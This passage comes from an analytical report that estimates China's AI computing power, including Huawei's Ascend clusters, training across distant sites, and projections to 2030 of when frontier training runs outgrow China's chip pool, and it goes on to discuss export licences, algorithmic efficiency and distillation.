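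Analysts disagree about how quickly this will improve. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, say Huawei's software ecosystem is already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They point out that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools in September 2026. The two companies have a strong reason to help each other, because DeepSeek lacked chips and Huawei had no leading laboratory to find faults in its system.

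Epoch AI accepts that this kind of cooperation could speed up progress, but notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. A successful V5 run on Ascend chips would be much better evidence for Shan and Patel's view than software releases.

### Huawei's 8,192-chip systems

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's current rack joins 72 chips, each of which can send 0.9 terabytes a second to the others even when all of them are transmitting. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 chips, each of which can send 0.4 terabytes a second under the same conditions. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, which together equal about 4,100 H100e.

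At that size Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods in the complete system. Huawei quotes 1 terabyte a second per chip, but Epoch AI explains that this is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

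The system's performance therefore depends on software that keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips. Models such as LongCat are relatively suitable because they consist of many "experts", only a few of which process each token. Engineers can spread the experts across many chips, and the messages between them are small. Nvidia's system also has a weakness, since bandwidth drops ninefold when data leaves the rack. Huawei's design could be competitive for some models, but the company hasn't published the measurements needed to check this, such as the bandwidth between two halves of the system.

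Huawei also plans to join SuperPoDs together. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists a SuperCluster of 64 SuperPoDs with more than 520,000 chips, or about 265,000 H100e. That is twice the size of the Ulanqab campus, but it would need more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei presented a faster chip roadmap in September, so the cluster may come sooner than the company first planned.

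### Training across distant sites

A developer without a single site big enough can split a run across several, as Google and OpenAI have done. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of the data. The sites then have to combine what their copies have learned, and the chips may sit idle while they do.

Suppose two sites train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and each training step takes 10 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each site must send the other 3.2 terabytes of updates.

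| Link between the sites | How often they exchange updates | Time per exchange | Speed compared with no waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terabits a second | Every step | 2.6 seconds | 80% |
| 1 terabit a second | Every step | 26 seconds | 28% |
| 1 terabit a second | Every 100 steps | 26 seconds | 97% |

The distance between sites adds little delay, because a signal crosses 2,000 km of optical fibre in about a hundredth of a second. The slowdown depends on the capacity of the link and how often the sites exchange updates. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by sending updates while the chips are still calculating. They can also exchange updates less often, but then the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the same amount of computation may improve the model less. The speeds in the table don't account for that loss.

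China has a research network linking 40 cities that might support this kind of training. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* gives its claimed efficiency as 98 percent of a single data centre's. That figure is close to the last row of the table, so it is possible. But it is weak evidence about frontier training unless we know the size of the model, the number of chips, and whether "efficiency" includes any loss in learning. A small model would have far less data to exchange than a frontier model.

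Chinese developers may not need to connect distant cities, since several of the largest sites are close together. VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's Horinger campus in Hohhot are in neighbouring cities in Inner Mongolia. If Epoch AI's forecast for December is right, the two campuses will together have about 227,000 H100e, mostly from 910Cs. A fast link could make them one training cluster with a fairly small loss of speed. Persuading two companies to commit their chips to the same project might be harder than linking the sites.

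### What a government could change

The Chinese government could remove some of these obstacles by requisitioning chips or merging laboratories. It already influences which companies buy H200s and what they use them for. Raymond's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* also cites a government plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in a national AI computing network between 2026 and 2030. But many companies would share that network, so funding it would not by itself give one laboratory most of its computing power.

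Requisitioning chips would disrupt the products of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba and slow experiments at every other laboratory. Moving installed chips would take time, so the government would probably take over whole data centres and connect them. These would contain a mixture of hardware, much of it unsuitable for the main run. A national project could make sense in an emergency or for one especially important model, but repeating it every year would be very disruptive.

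Accepting longer runs would be easier. Training for 18 months instead of nine doubles the total operations without more chips. That makes up for six months of growth in frontier training compute at a rate of fourfold a year, but a developer can't keep doubling the length of its runs. By the calculation behind Epoch AI's 8.6-month optimum, an 18-month run also delivers about 30 percent less effective compute than a nine-month run that ends on the same date.

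### Whether electricity helps

China has an advantage in electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy for AI, but the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, suggest that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it close the gap with the US. Caixin Global (2026) reports that abundant, cheap green power is a major reason Alibaba's cloud business likes Ulanqab, where green power supplies 90 percent of the electricity for the company's data centre.

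Chinese AI sites need cheap, plentiful electricity because their chips are less efficient. The Ulanqab campus uses about twice as much power capacity per H100e as Colossus 2, Horinger 2.5 times as much, and Alibaba's H20s in Zhangbei more than six times as much. Cheap electricity makes these chips affordable to run, and plentiful electricity lets a company put a very large number of them in one place.

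But electricity isn't the main limit on Chinese training. At Horinger's efficiency, all 1.8 million H100e inside China would need 3.8 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the 40 gigawatts of data centre capacity that Raymond reports for the country. More electricity would make large clusters easier to build, which would raise the usable share somewhat, but it wouldn't ease the memory shortage that limits how many chips Huawei can make.

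### A low, a middle and a high share

The next table multiplies the deductions for three cases. It counts slower training as a loss of chips so that the results can be compared directly with the earlier chip requirements, which assume 40 percent utilisation. The percentages are judgements rather than measurements, especially in the first row, because Chinese companies don't publish how many chips they have.

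| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool one project controls | 15% | 30% | 80% |
| Part of that available for the run | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Part of that compatible and possible to connect | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Training work compared with Nvidia chips of the same rated speed | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| Speed left after delays between sites | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| **Usable share** | **1.3%** | **7%** | **26%** |
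| Equivalent from 1.8 million H100e | 24,000 | 120,000 | 460,000 |
| Largest nine-month run (FLOP) | 2×10^26 | 1.2×10^27 | 4×10^27 |

In the low case, one large company with 15 percent of the computing power inside China trains a model without disrupting its business. That share is about twice the 7 percent at the Ulanqab campus. The company uses a quarter of its chips for the run, close to the share that training takes in ChinaTalk's demand estimate. Before subtracting the loss from slower training, the cluster would have 47,000 H100e, about two and a half times as many as Meituan's cluster probably had.

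The middle case requires one very large company to give the run priority, or two companies to combine their chips. The project would have 216,000 H100e before subtracting losses from slower chips and links, slightly less than the Ulanqab and Horinger campuses should have together at the end of 2026. This seems the most reasonable assumption for a determined Chinese project in the next year or two. No one has shown that a run this large works on Chinese chips, but it wouldn't require the government to take over the industry.

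The high case requires the project to use nearly nine-tenths of the country's Huawei chips and leave most of the Nvidia chips to serve users. It also assumes that Huawei's software improves about as much as Shan and Patel expect, and that engineers can connect many sites with little delay.

The high share is about 20 times the low one. The two rows on who controls the chips and how much other work they are willing to give up account for a 15-fold difference, and the three rows on hardware and networks add about 30 percent. In the middle case, China's present stock could support a run more than twice the size of Grok 4's. Only the high case would allow a run that matches the high estimate of frontier training compute at the end of 2026, 4×10^27 FLOP.

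## Projections to 2030 under different assumptions

The Institute for Progress forecasts that China's AI computing power from all sources will reach 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 and, if the trends before the November rule had continued, 8.8 million at the end of 2027. That is about 1.9-fold growth in a year, less than half the fourfold rate for frontier training compute. If both rates hold, the largest training run will eventually need more chips than China has. When that happens depends mostly on how much compute the largest training runs use today and how much of China's computing power one project can use.

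### What the forecast adds together

The total covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented on foreign cloud platforms, according to ServerNews. 정 reports that rented capacity provides about 24 percent of the total in 2026 and smuggled chips about 22 percent, or roughly 1 million H100e each. Chinese-made chips and legal imports provide the other 2.6 million.

Two other figures give a rough split of the 2027 total. American designs make up about 65 percent of it, and ChinaTalk counts 460,000 H100e of legally bought foreign chips. The table assumes that all rented chips are American designs.

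| Millions of H100e | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| American designs inside China | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Chinese designs | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 | 4.2 |

On this split, Chinese designers add about 1 million H100e in 2027, less than the 1.1 to 1.6 million they probably produce in 2026. That fits with Huawei running out of foreign memory. The split also implies that about three-quarters of the growth in the forecast comes from American chips, which Washington is trying to keep from China.

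Adding estimates of rented and smuggled chips can count the same chip twice. Rhodium Group describes the Singapore company Megaspeed as under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, which would make its chips rented capacity. But Epoch AI's list of suspected smuggling includes 111,000 H100e that Megaspeed bought. Anyone who estimates rentals from data centre contracts and smuggling from criminal cases could include the same servers in both.

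Other chips are hard to classify. The H200s in Hong Kong count as legal exports in American records, but they aren't running anywhere. Ascends with dies that Huawei obtained illegally from TSMC could count as domestic production or smuggling. A Chinese cloud company may rent chips in Malaysia and resell the time to a start-up, in which case adding both companies' contracts would count the same chips twice.

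The growth factor of 1.9 looks reasonable because it is close to the previous year's. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has smuggled 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of its total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress total for the end of 2026, excluding rentals, is 3.6 million H100e, or 1.8 times as much.

Ownership data suggest a similar growth rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. If that figure excludes smuggled chips, adding them raises the total to about 1.7 million H100e and implies 2.1-fold growth in 2026. But China's share of the world total has been falling, so other countries have been adding computing power even faster.

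### When one training run outgrows the pool

Suppose a project can use a share s of a pool of C chips, and the largest training run needs N chips. The pool grows by a factor gC each year and the largest run by a factor gF. After t years the project has s × C × gC^t chips, and matching the largest run takes N × gF^t. Setting these equal and solving for t gives the crossing time, when the project can no longer match the frontier:

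t = ln(s × C / N) / ln(gF / gC)

The top of the fraction measures the project's head start, and the bottom measures how quickly it shrinks. If s × C is less than N, t is negative and the project already can't match the largest run. If gC is as large as gF, the head start never runs out.

If frontier training compute grows 4× a year (gF = 4) and China's computing power outside US control grows 1.9× a year (gC = 1.9), the ratio of China's computing power to what a frontier training run needs halves about every 11 months. A 100-day frontier run at the end of 2026 would need about 146,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) under the low starting estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP, or about 1.2 million under the high estimate of 4×10^27 FLOP.

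| Share of the pool in one run | High start | Low start |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 percent | Already too small | 1.5 years |

China's whole pool would fall below one frontier run in late 2028 or in the summer of 2031, depending on the assumptions. No country could put its whole pool into one run, so the second row is more realistic. A tenth of 4.6 million H100e is 460,000, nearly four times the estimated size of the Ulanqab campus. That share is slightly higher than the 7 percent treated as usable in the middle case. From the low start, a project of that size would keep pace with frontier runs until the middle of 2028.

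Longer runs would give China more time. A nine-month run needs only about 37 percent as many chips as a 100-day run, which delays each crossing by 16 months. But to finish on the same date, the longer run has to start almost six months earlier, when the pool is smaller, and this reduces the delay to about 11 months.

### Five paths for China's supply

The formula assumes that the pool keeps growing at the same rate, which becomes harder to sustain every year. If the pool grew 1.9-fold a year, China would add 4.2 million H100e in 2027 and 29 million in 2030. Projecting each source separately shows where those chips would have to come from.

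The five projections below also show how much each American restriction could remove.

- Pre-November trends: the whole pool keeps growing 1.9-fold a year.
- Rentals end: Chinese companies lose their rented chips during 2027. The rest of the pool grows from 3.6 million to 6.0 million H100e, as in the Institute for Progress forecast, and then keeps growing at the same rate, about 1.7-fold a year.
- Rentals and smuggling end: chips already in China stay there, but only Chinese designers add more. They add 1 million H100e in 2027 and 1.5 million in 2028, then double their output each year to 6 million in 2030.
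- Renewed H200 sales: rentals and smuggling end, but China imports a million H200s every year from 2027.
- Optimistic memory: rentals and smuggling end, but Chinese output climbs to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is the top of the range that Epoch AI gives for Huawei if Chinese memory production expands very quickly.

The last two rows show how many chips the largest run would need if it lasted 100 days and grew fourfold a year.

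| Millions of H100e at the end of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-November trends | 4.6 | 8.8 | 17 | 32 | 62 |
| Rentals end | 4.6 | 6.0 | 10 | 17 | 28 |
| Rentals and smuggling end | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 15 |
| Renewed H200 sales | 4.6 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 12 | 19 |
| Optimistic memory | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 11 | 29 |
| Largest run, low start | 0.15 | 0.59 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 37 |
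| Largest run, high start | 1.2 | 4.7 | 19 | 75 | 300 |

China ends 2030 with more chips than the largest run needs only on the first path, and only from the low start. More than half of those chips would be rented. The first two rows differ by 34 million H100e in 2030. Running that many would take about 9 gigawatts of foreign data centres, even if chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate. That is almost four times the capacity under contract in Johor. Even without the November rule, Chinese companies would have had trouble renting that much.

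The path without rentals still depends heavily on smuggling. If Chinese designers produce 6 million H100e in 2030, about 5 million more would have to come from elsewhere that year. Smugglers could deliver about that much if they kept moving as many chips a year as in 2025, because each chip would be faster.

If both rentals and smuggling end, the pool doesn't grow in 2027, because the loss of rented chips offsets a year of Chinese production. Frontier training compute quadruples that year. China doesn't recover this relative loss by 2030 on any of the last three paths.

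The next table gives the month in which the largest run exceeds the pool on each path. The months help compare the paths, but the inputs are much too rough to predict a date.

| Path | Whole pool, high start | Whole pool, low start | 10 percent share, low start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-November trends | November 2028 | August 2031 | July 2028 |
| Rentals end | April 2028 | August 2030 | January 2028 |
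| Rentals and smuggling end | December 2027 | December 2029 | October 2027 |
| Renewed H200 sales | March 2028 | April 2030 | December 2027 |
| Optimistic memory | December 2027 | June 2030 | October 2027 |

From the low starting point, if rentals and smuggling end, frontier training needs exceed the compute of the whole pool 20 months sooner. For a project with a tenth of the pool, this happens only nine months sooner, because the project falls short before the two scenarios have had much time to diverge.

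Faster memory production, by contrast, adds six months for the whole pool but makes no difference to a project that falls behind in 2027, since most of the extra chips arrive in 2029 and 2030. On this path the pool grows 2.6-fold in 2030, faster than on any other path but still well below the frontier's fourfold growth.

Nine-month runs would let a project with a tenth of the pool keep up until some time between September 2028 and November 2029, depending on the path. They would also greatly narrow the gap between the whole pool and the compute it needs from the low start. The largest run of 2030 would need about 14 million H100e. The smallest pool in the table would have only about 10 million in March, when a run ending in December would have to start, though it would reach 15 million by the end of the year.

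### If the frontier slows down

Fourfold annual growth in frontier training compute may not last until 2030. In a slower case, it would grow only as fast as chip sales have recently, about 2.5-fold a year.

The next table applies the crossing formula to the pre-November trends with different growth rates for the frontier.

| Frontier growth per year | Whole pool, high start | Whole pool, low start | 10 percent share, low start |
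|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 4-fold | 1.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 3-fold | 3.0 years | 7.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 12.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 2-fold | 27 years | 67 years | 22 years |

At 2.5-fold growth in frontier training compute, a project with a tenth of the pool would keep up until early 2031. At twofold growth, the formula gives decades, but only because the two sides are growing at nearly the same speed. A small change in either rate would move the date when the project falls behind by many years.

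But this result depends on China keeping its foreign supply. If rentals and smuggling both end, a project with a tenth of the pool falls behind in May 2028 at 2.5-fold frontier growth and in February 2029 at twofold growth. Slower frontier growth delays this point by a few months in the first case and a little over a year in the second, but it doesn't let the project keep up through 2030.

The frontier could also slow down because governments or companies choose to slow it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can safely slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think instead that America can slow down safely only if China does too. The projections give some support to the second view. If the frontier grew 2- to 2.5-fold a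 year, a large Chinese project could have stayed level for years under the pre-November trends, but not if rentals and smuggling ended.

The size of future data centres gives another check on the frontier's growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. A nine-month run in 2030 would need just under 4 gigawatts from the low start, so it would fit on that machine. From the high start it would need nearly 30 gigawatts, or about three such machines, which is another reason to expect slower growth if the largest run today is already near 4×10^27 FLOP.

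### Which assumptions change the answer

Even large errors in the number of chips have a limited effect on the crossing date, because it depends on the logarithm of the pool's size. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and the pool grows 1.9-fold, doubling the pool delays the crossing by only 11 months. The table shows how much other changes would move the date.

| Change | Effect on the crossing |
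|---|---|
| One-fifth of the 4.6 million turn out to be duplicates | 4 months earlier |
| The pool is 2.8 million H100e | 8 months earlier |
| China has 2.1 million smuggled H100e instead of 1 million | 3 months later |
| Utilisation is 25 percent instead of 40 percent | 8 months earlier |
| Runs last nine months instead of 100 days | 16 months later |
| The frontier starts from the high estimate instead of the low one | 2.8 years earlier |
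| One project can use 10 percent of the pool instead of all of it | 3.1 years earlier |

The 2.8 million figure is ChinaTalk's estimate from earlier in 2026, based on demand for computing power. It nearly matches ChinaTalk's separate count of chips. Chips that China added during the rest of the year could explain most of the gap between this figure and the Institute for Progress's estimate, so the two don't necessarily disagree. The higher smuggling figure is the top of the range implied by the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that Nanos and colleagues believe have reached China.

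Different estimates of how many chips China has therefore shift the crossing date by months, while different assumptions about the frontier's starting point and the share of compute available to one project each shift it by about three years. Better smuggling estimates would help enforcement but do little to settle whether China can keep pace. Reliable figures for the largest training runs of 2026 would help far more with that question.

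With fourfold frontier growth, the pool would have to reach about 370 million H100e by the end of 2030 for a tenth of it to be enough. That is six times as much as on the most favourable path in the table, and the pool would have to triple every year to get there. A project could also try to use a larger share, but matching the low-start run at the end of 2030 would require about 60 percent of the pool on the pre-November path and more than the whole pool on the others.

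Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. Pooling would help, because the crossing depends as much on the share of chips in one project as on the total. Raising that share from 10 percent to 26 percent, the high estimate of what one run could use, would delay the crossing by about 15 months. But the largest American companies already have enough chips to limit this advantage. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 60 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for China, which includes chips rented abroad.

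### How much time licensed sales buy

If the roughly 880,000 H100e that the United States approved for export are added to a pool of 4.6 million, the formula gives a crossing about three months later. This overstates the effect of a single sale, because the formula assumes that the extra chips grow 1.9-fold a year with the rest of the pool.

If China receives the chips once and the rest of the pool grows as before, the sale delays the crossing by about four weeks from the high start. From the low start the delay is only five days, because the pool would be about 90 million H100e when the crossing happens in 2031. If rentals and smuggling end, China has fewer other chips, so the same sale delays the crossing from the low start by about five weeks.

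Repeated H200 sales postpone the crossing somewhat longer, by two to four months compared with the same path without them. This path assumes sales of a million chips every year. In March, IFP (2026) estimated that the January rule could permit exports of up to that many.

Those gains may be too high in the later years. IFP found that earlier generations of AI chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. The H200 came out in late 2024, so by that pattern it would leave frontier training around the end of 2028. Chinese companies may use it for longer because they have fewer alternatives, but an H200 that arrives in 2030 would probably be more useful for serving users and running experiments than for frontier training.

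Licences could matter much more in the short term. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips. If these were all H200s in one cluster, they would be just enough for a 100-day run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the low estimate for the frontier today. A year later, the largest run would need four times as many chips. A licence can therefore determine whether a particular company can train a frontier-scale model in 2027, even if it hardly affects China's position in 2030.

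Delaying the crossing by a year would take about 5 million extra H100e at the end of 2026, more than companies have asked to export. Selling newer chips would be a more practical way to reach such quantities. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell design, would cost about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, and an H200 cluster about 50 percent more.

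Even so, no realistic licensing policy would let the whole pool grow as fast as the frontier. To quadruple the pool every year, China would have to add about 14 million H100e in 2027 and 880 million in 2030. If world sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, those additions would be 17 percent of all new AI computing power in 2027 and almost 70 percent in 2030.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group models two scenarios for American policy, each with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production. The leads in the table take into account all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

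| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, weak Chinese expansion | US lead in 2030, strong Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals that steer Chinese companies to American clouds | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

American policy makes more difference than Chinese factory expansion in 2027, but factory expansion matters more by 2030. Strong expansion under strict US enforcement leaves China in the same position as weak expansion under a policy of deals. This is consistent with the year-by-year projections, in which faster memory production makes little difference before 2029.

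Rhodium's results for 2030 also depend on how quickly American computing power grows. If rentals and smuggling end, the Chinese pool in the projections above grows 3.3-fold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. With flat spending on AI chips, the world's stock of them would grow about 4.4-fold over the same period. If the United States kept its share of that stock, a 12-fold American lead would widen to about 16-fold, close to Rhodium's 17. If chip sales instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the lead would reach almost 60-fold.

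Rhodium's strong expansion scenario looks very optimistic by comparison. Even with flat spending on chips, China's pool would have to grow more than tenfold in three years to cut the American lead from 12-fold to 5-fold, but it grows a little over sixfold in the optimistic memory case. McGuire is even more pessimistic about the near term, and calculates that Huawei would produce less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027.

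China could narrow the American lead and still fall behind the growth in frontier training compute. In Rhodium's best outcome for China, the lead falls from sevenfold to threefold. With flat spending on chips, that would mean about tenfold growth in Chinese computing power over three years, while the largest training run would grow 64-fold if it quadrupled each year. Much of the Chinese computing power in that scenario would be in American clouds, so it would not count as outside US control.

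Published ratios for the present also differ. Parrack's is nine to one, while ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress gives about 16 to one for the computing power used to train AI. The second figure may be higher partly because the United States uses a larger share of its computing power for training, so the difference is not evidence of a change over time.

### China's target for 2030

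China reportedly aims to have 9,800 exaflops of AI computing power by 2030. That equals about 10 million H100e if the target refers to dense 16-bit arithmetic, or about 5 million if it refers to 8-bit. Even 10 million H100e is below every projected path for the end of 2030, and below the 14 million that a single nine-month frontier run would need from the low start.

The growth rate implied by the target is easier to interpret than its size. A Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If the speech and the target use the same number format, whichever it is, China is planning for growth of about 44% a year. At that rate the total would double about every two years, while frontier training compute growing fourfold a year would double every six months.

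The target probably leaves out chips rented abroad and may also leave out smuggled ones. Governments also sometimes set targets they expect to beat. The target is therefore better evidence of what Chinese planners think they can count on than of the most China could achieve.

The national data centre plan looks modest on the same scale. James (2026) reports in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese and that local production could be too limited to meet the projected 2028 timeline. If half of the money goes on chips, and four-fifths of that buys Ascend 950DTs at about $20,000 each, a price Epoch AI considers reasonable, the plan would pay for about 3 million H100e of Chinese chips. Chinese designers will probably produce only 3.6 to 4.1 million H100e from 2026 to 2028, so the network would take most of their output.

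If the rest of the chip budget bought H200s at $25,000 each, it would add 1.2 million H100e. Together, the purchases would cover about half the gap between China's official total for 2025 and the 2030 target in 16-bit terms. Chips will get cheaper, so the budget may buy more than that. But purchases of Chinese chips are limited by how fast CXMT and SMIC make the parts, and a plan that reserves most of the chips for a shared national network leaves fewer for any one company's training cluster.

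## What a compute gap means for the models themselves

The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about 6.5 months, according to Institute for Progress figures reported by ServerNews. One objection to measuring the competition in chips is that a wider compute gap may not matter much if a 16-fold disadvantage has left China only half a year behind.

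### How the two gaps fit together

The first figure compares the computing power available to the two countries, and the second compares the dates on which their models reached the same ability. ServerNews reports the institute's results but not its methods. Epoch AI has made a similar estimate of the lag by combining each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measuring how much earlier an American model reached a Chinese model's score. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 passed that score in April. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

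Other estimates differ. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the lag at six to nine months and the American advantage in computing power at sevenfold. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the lag at only two to three months. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of test, since two models can seem almost equal on everyday questions and still differ a lot on the hardest tasks. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* cites a gap of 2.7 percent in March 2026 on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

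National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual training runs. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes a fivefold American advantage in computing power but expects a lag of only three to six months, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. It puts Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China has 15 percent and combines two-thirds of that in one project, which would then have at least as much as OpenAI.

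Even the ratio between two runs is a poor guide to which model is better, as Epoch AI's data show.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 3.6×10^24 | 138.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 145.1 |

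GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the training compute. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 used about 120 times as much. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be many times too high for the Chinese models' training runs to be comparable in size.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better training methods, model designs and data cut the compute needed for a fixed level of ability about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and assumed that:

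C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The value of k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, since those models share methods and data, and it averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. After a year, a developer can therefore reach the same C with about a sixth of the compute, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

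The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on three families of Meta's Llama models, which imply improvements of about fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold a year. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, an assumption they had too little data to test.

The sixfold figure can be used to convert a compute gap into time. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold a year, the frontier's effective compute grows 24-fold a year. A developer with the same methods but a sixteenth of the compute is then ln 16 / ln 24 years behind, or about 10.5 months. A 6.5-month lag corresponds to only a 5.6-fold gap in effective compute. The remaining factor of 2.9 must come from something else, such as Chinese companies concentrating their chips better, using them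 more efficiently or learning from American models.

Individual models can differ greatly from these averages. DeepSeek-V3.1 matched Grok 3 six months later with about a hundredth of the compute. Average progress over six months would have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 2.4. xAI may have been unusually inefficient in using its chips, or DeepSeek may have had unusually good methods and data.

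### Fixed thresholds and a moving frontier

A country can fall further behind the frontier every year and still reach any particular level of ability. Suppose a Chinese project starts with a sixteenth of the frontier's training compute at the end of 2026. Its compute grows 1.7-fold a year, the same rate as China's pool on the projected path without rentals, while the frontier grows fourfold a year from the low starting point. Methods improve sixfold a year for both. The table follows the level of ability that the frontier first reaches at the end of 2027, with a run of 2×10^27 FLOP.

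| End of year | Compute needed for that level | Frontier run | Chinese run | Frontier ÷ Chinese run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.2×10^28 | 5×10^26 | 3.1×10^25 | 16 |
| 2027 | 2×10^27 | 2×10^27 | 5.3×10^25 | 38 |
| 2028 | 3.3×10^26 | 8×10^27 | 9.0×10^25 | 89 |
| 2029 | 5.6×10^25 | 3.2×10^28 | 1.5×10^26 | 208 |

The Chinese project reaches the level around July 2029, 19 months after the frontier. By then the gap in training compute has grown from 16-fold to about 140-fold. If R is the compute gap when the frontier reaches a level, a is the yearly improvement in methods and g is the yearly growth of the project's compute, the delay in years is:

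delay = ln R / ln(a × g)

If the project's compute never grew, the project would still reach the level 28 months after the frontier. The delay depends much more on how fast methods improve than on compute growth. With compute growing 1.7-fold a year, the delay would be 27 months if methods improved threefold a year and nearly seven years if they didn't improve.

The delay also lengthens with each new level. In this example, China reaches the frontier's end-of-2028 level 23 months late and its end-of-2029 level 28 months late. Published estimates of the lag don't show this, because they measure how long ago American models reached China's present level. When the compute gap is widening, China will take longer than that to reach America's present level.

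Whether China keeps pace therefore matters most to people who care about who has the best model, while those worried about a specific dangerous ability need to know when China will reach it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the Firefox team used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A delay of a year or two before China has a similar model could be very valuable if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities, but chip controls are unlikely to make the delay permanent.

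One successful project may be enough to spread the ability. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, other people can run the model and remove its safeguards with far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the research and training, and its data centres also generate the answers. CNAS (2026) points out that this leaves Chinese developers more of their limited computing power for other uses. Once one Chinese company has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model too.

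Distillation can shorten the lag, but it doesn't give China any more chips. It also depends on someone else first building a better model, so it is more useful for following the frontier than for overtaking it. Anthropic notes that a developer still needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress, partly because a distilled model's own training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher.

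Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers, and OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. China has rejected American accusations that its developers engage in aggressive and malicious distillation, according to ServerNews. The American companies have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the Institute for Progress also considers it a key reason that Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones.

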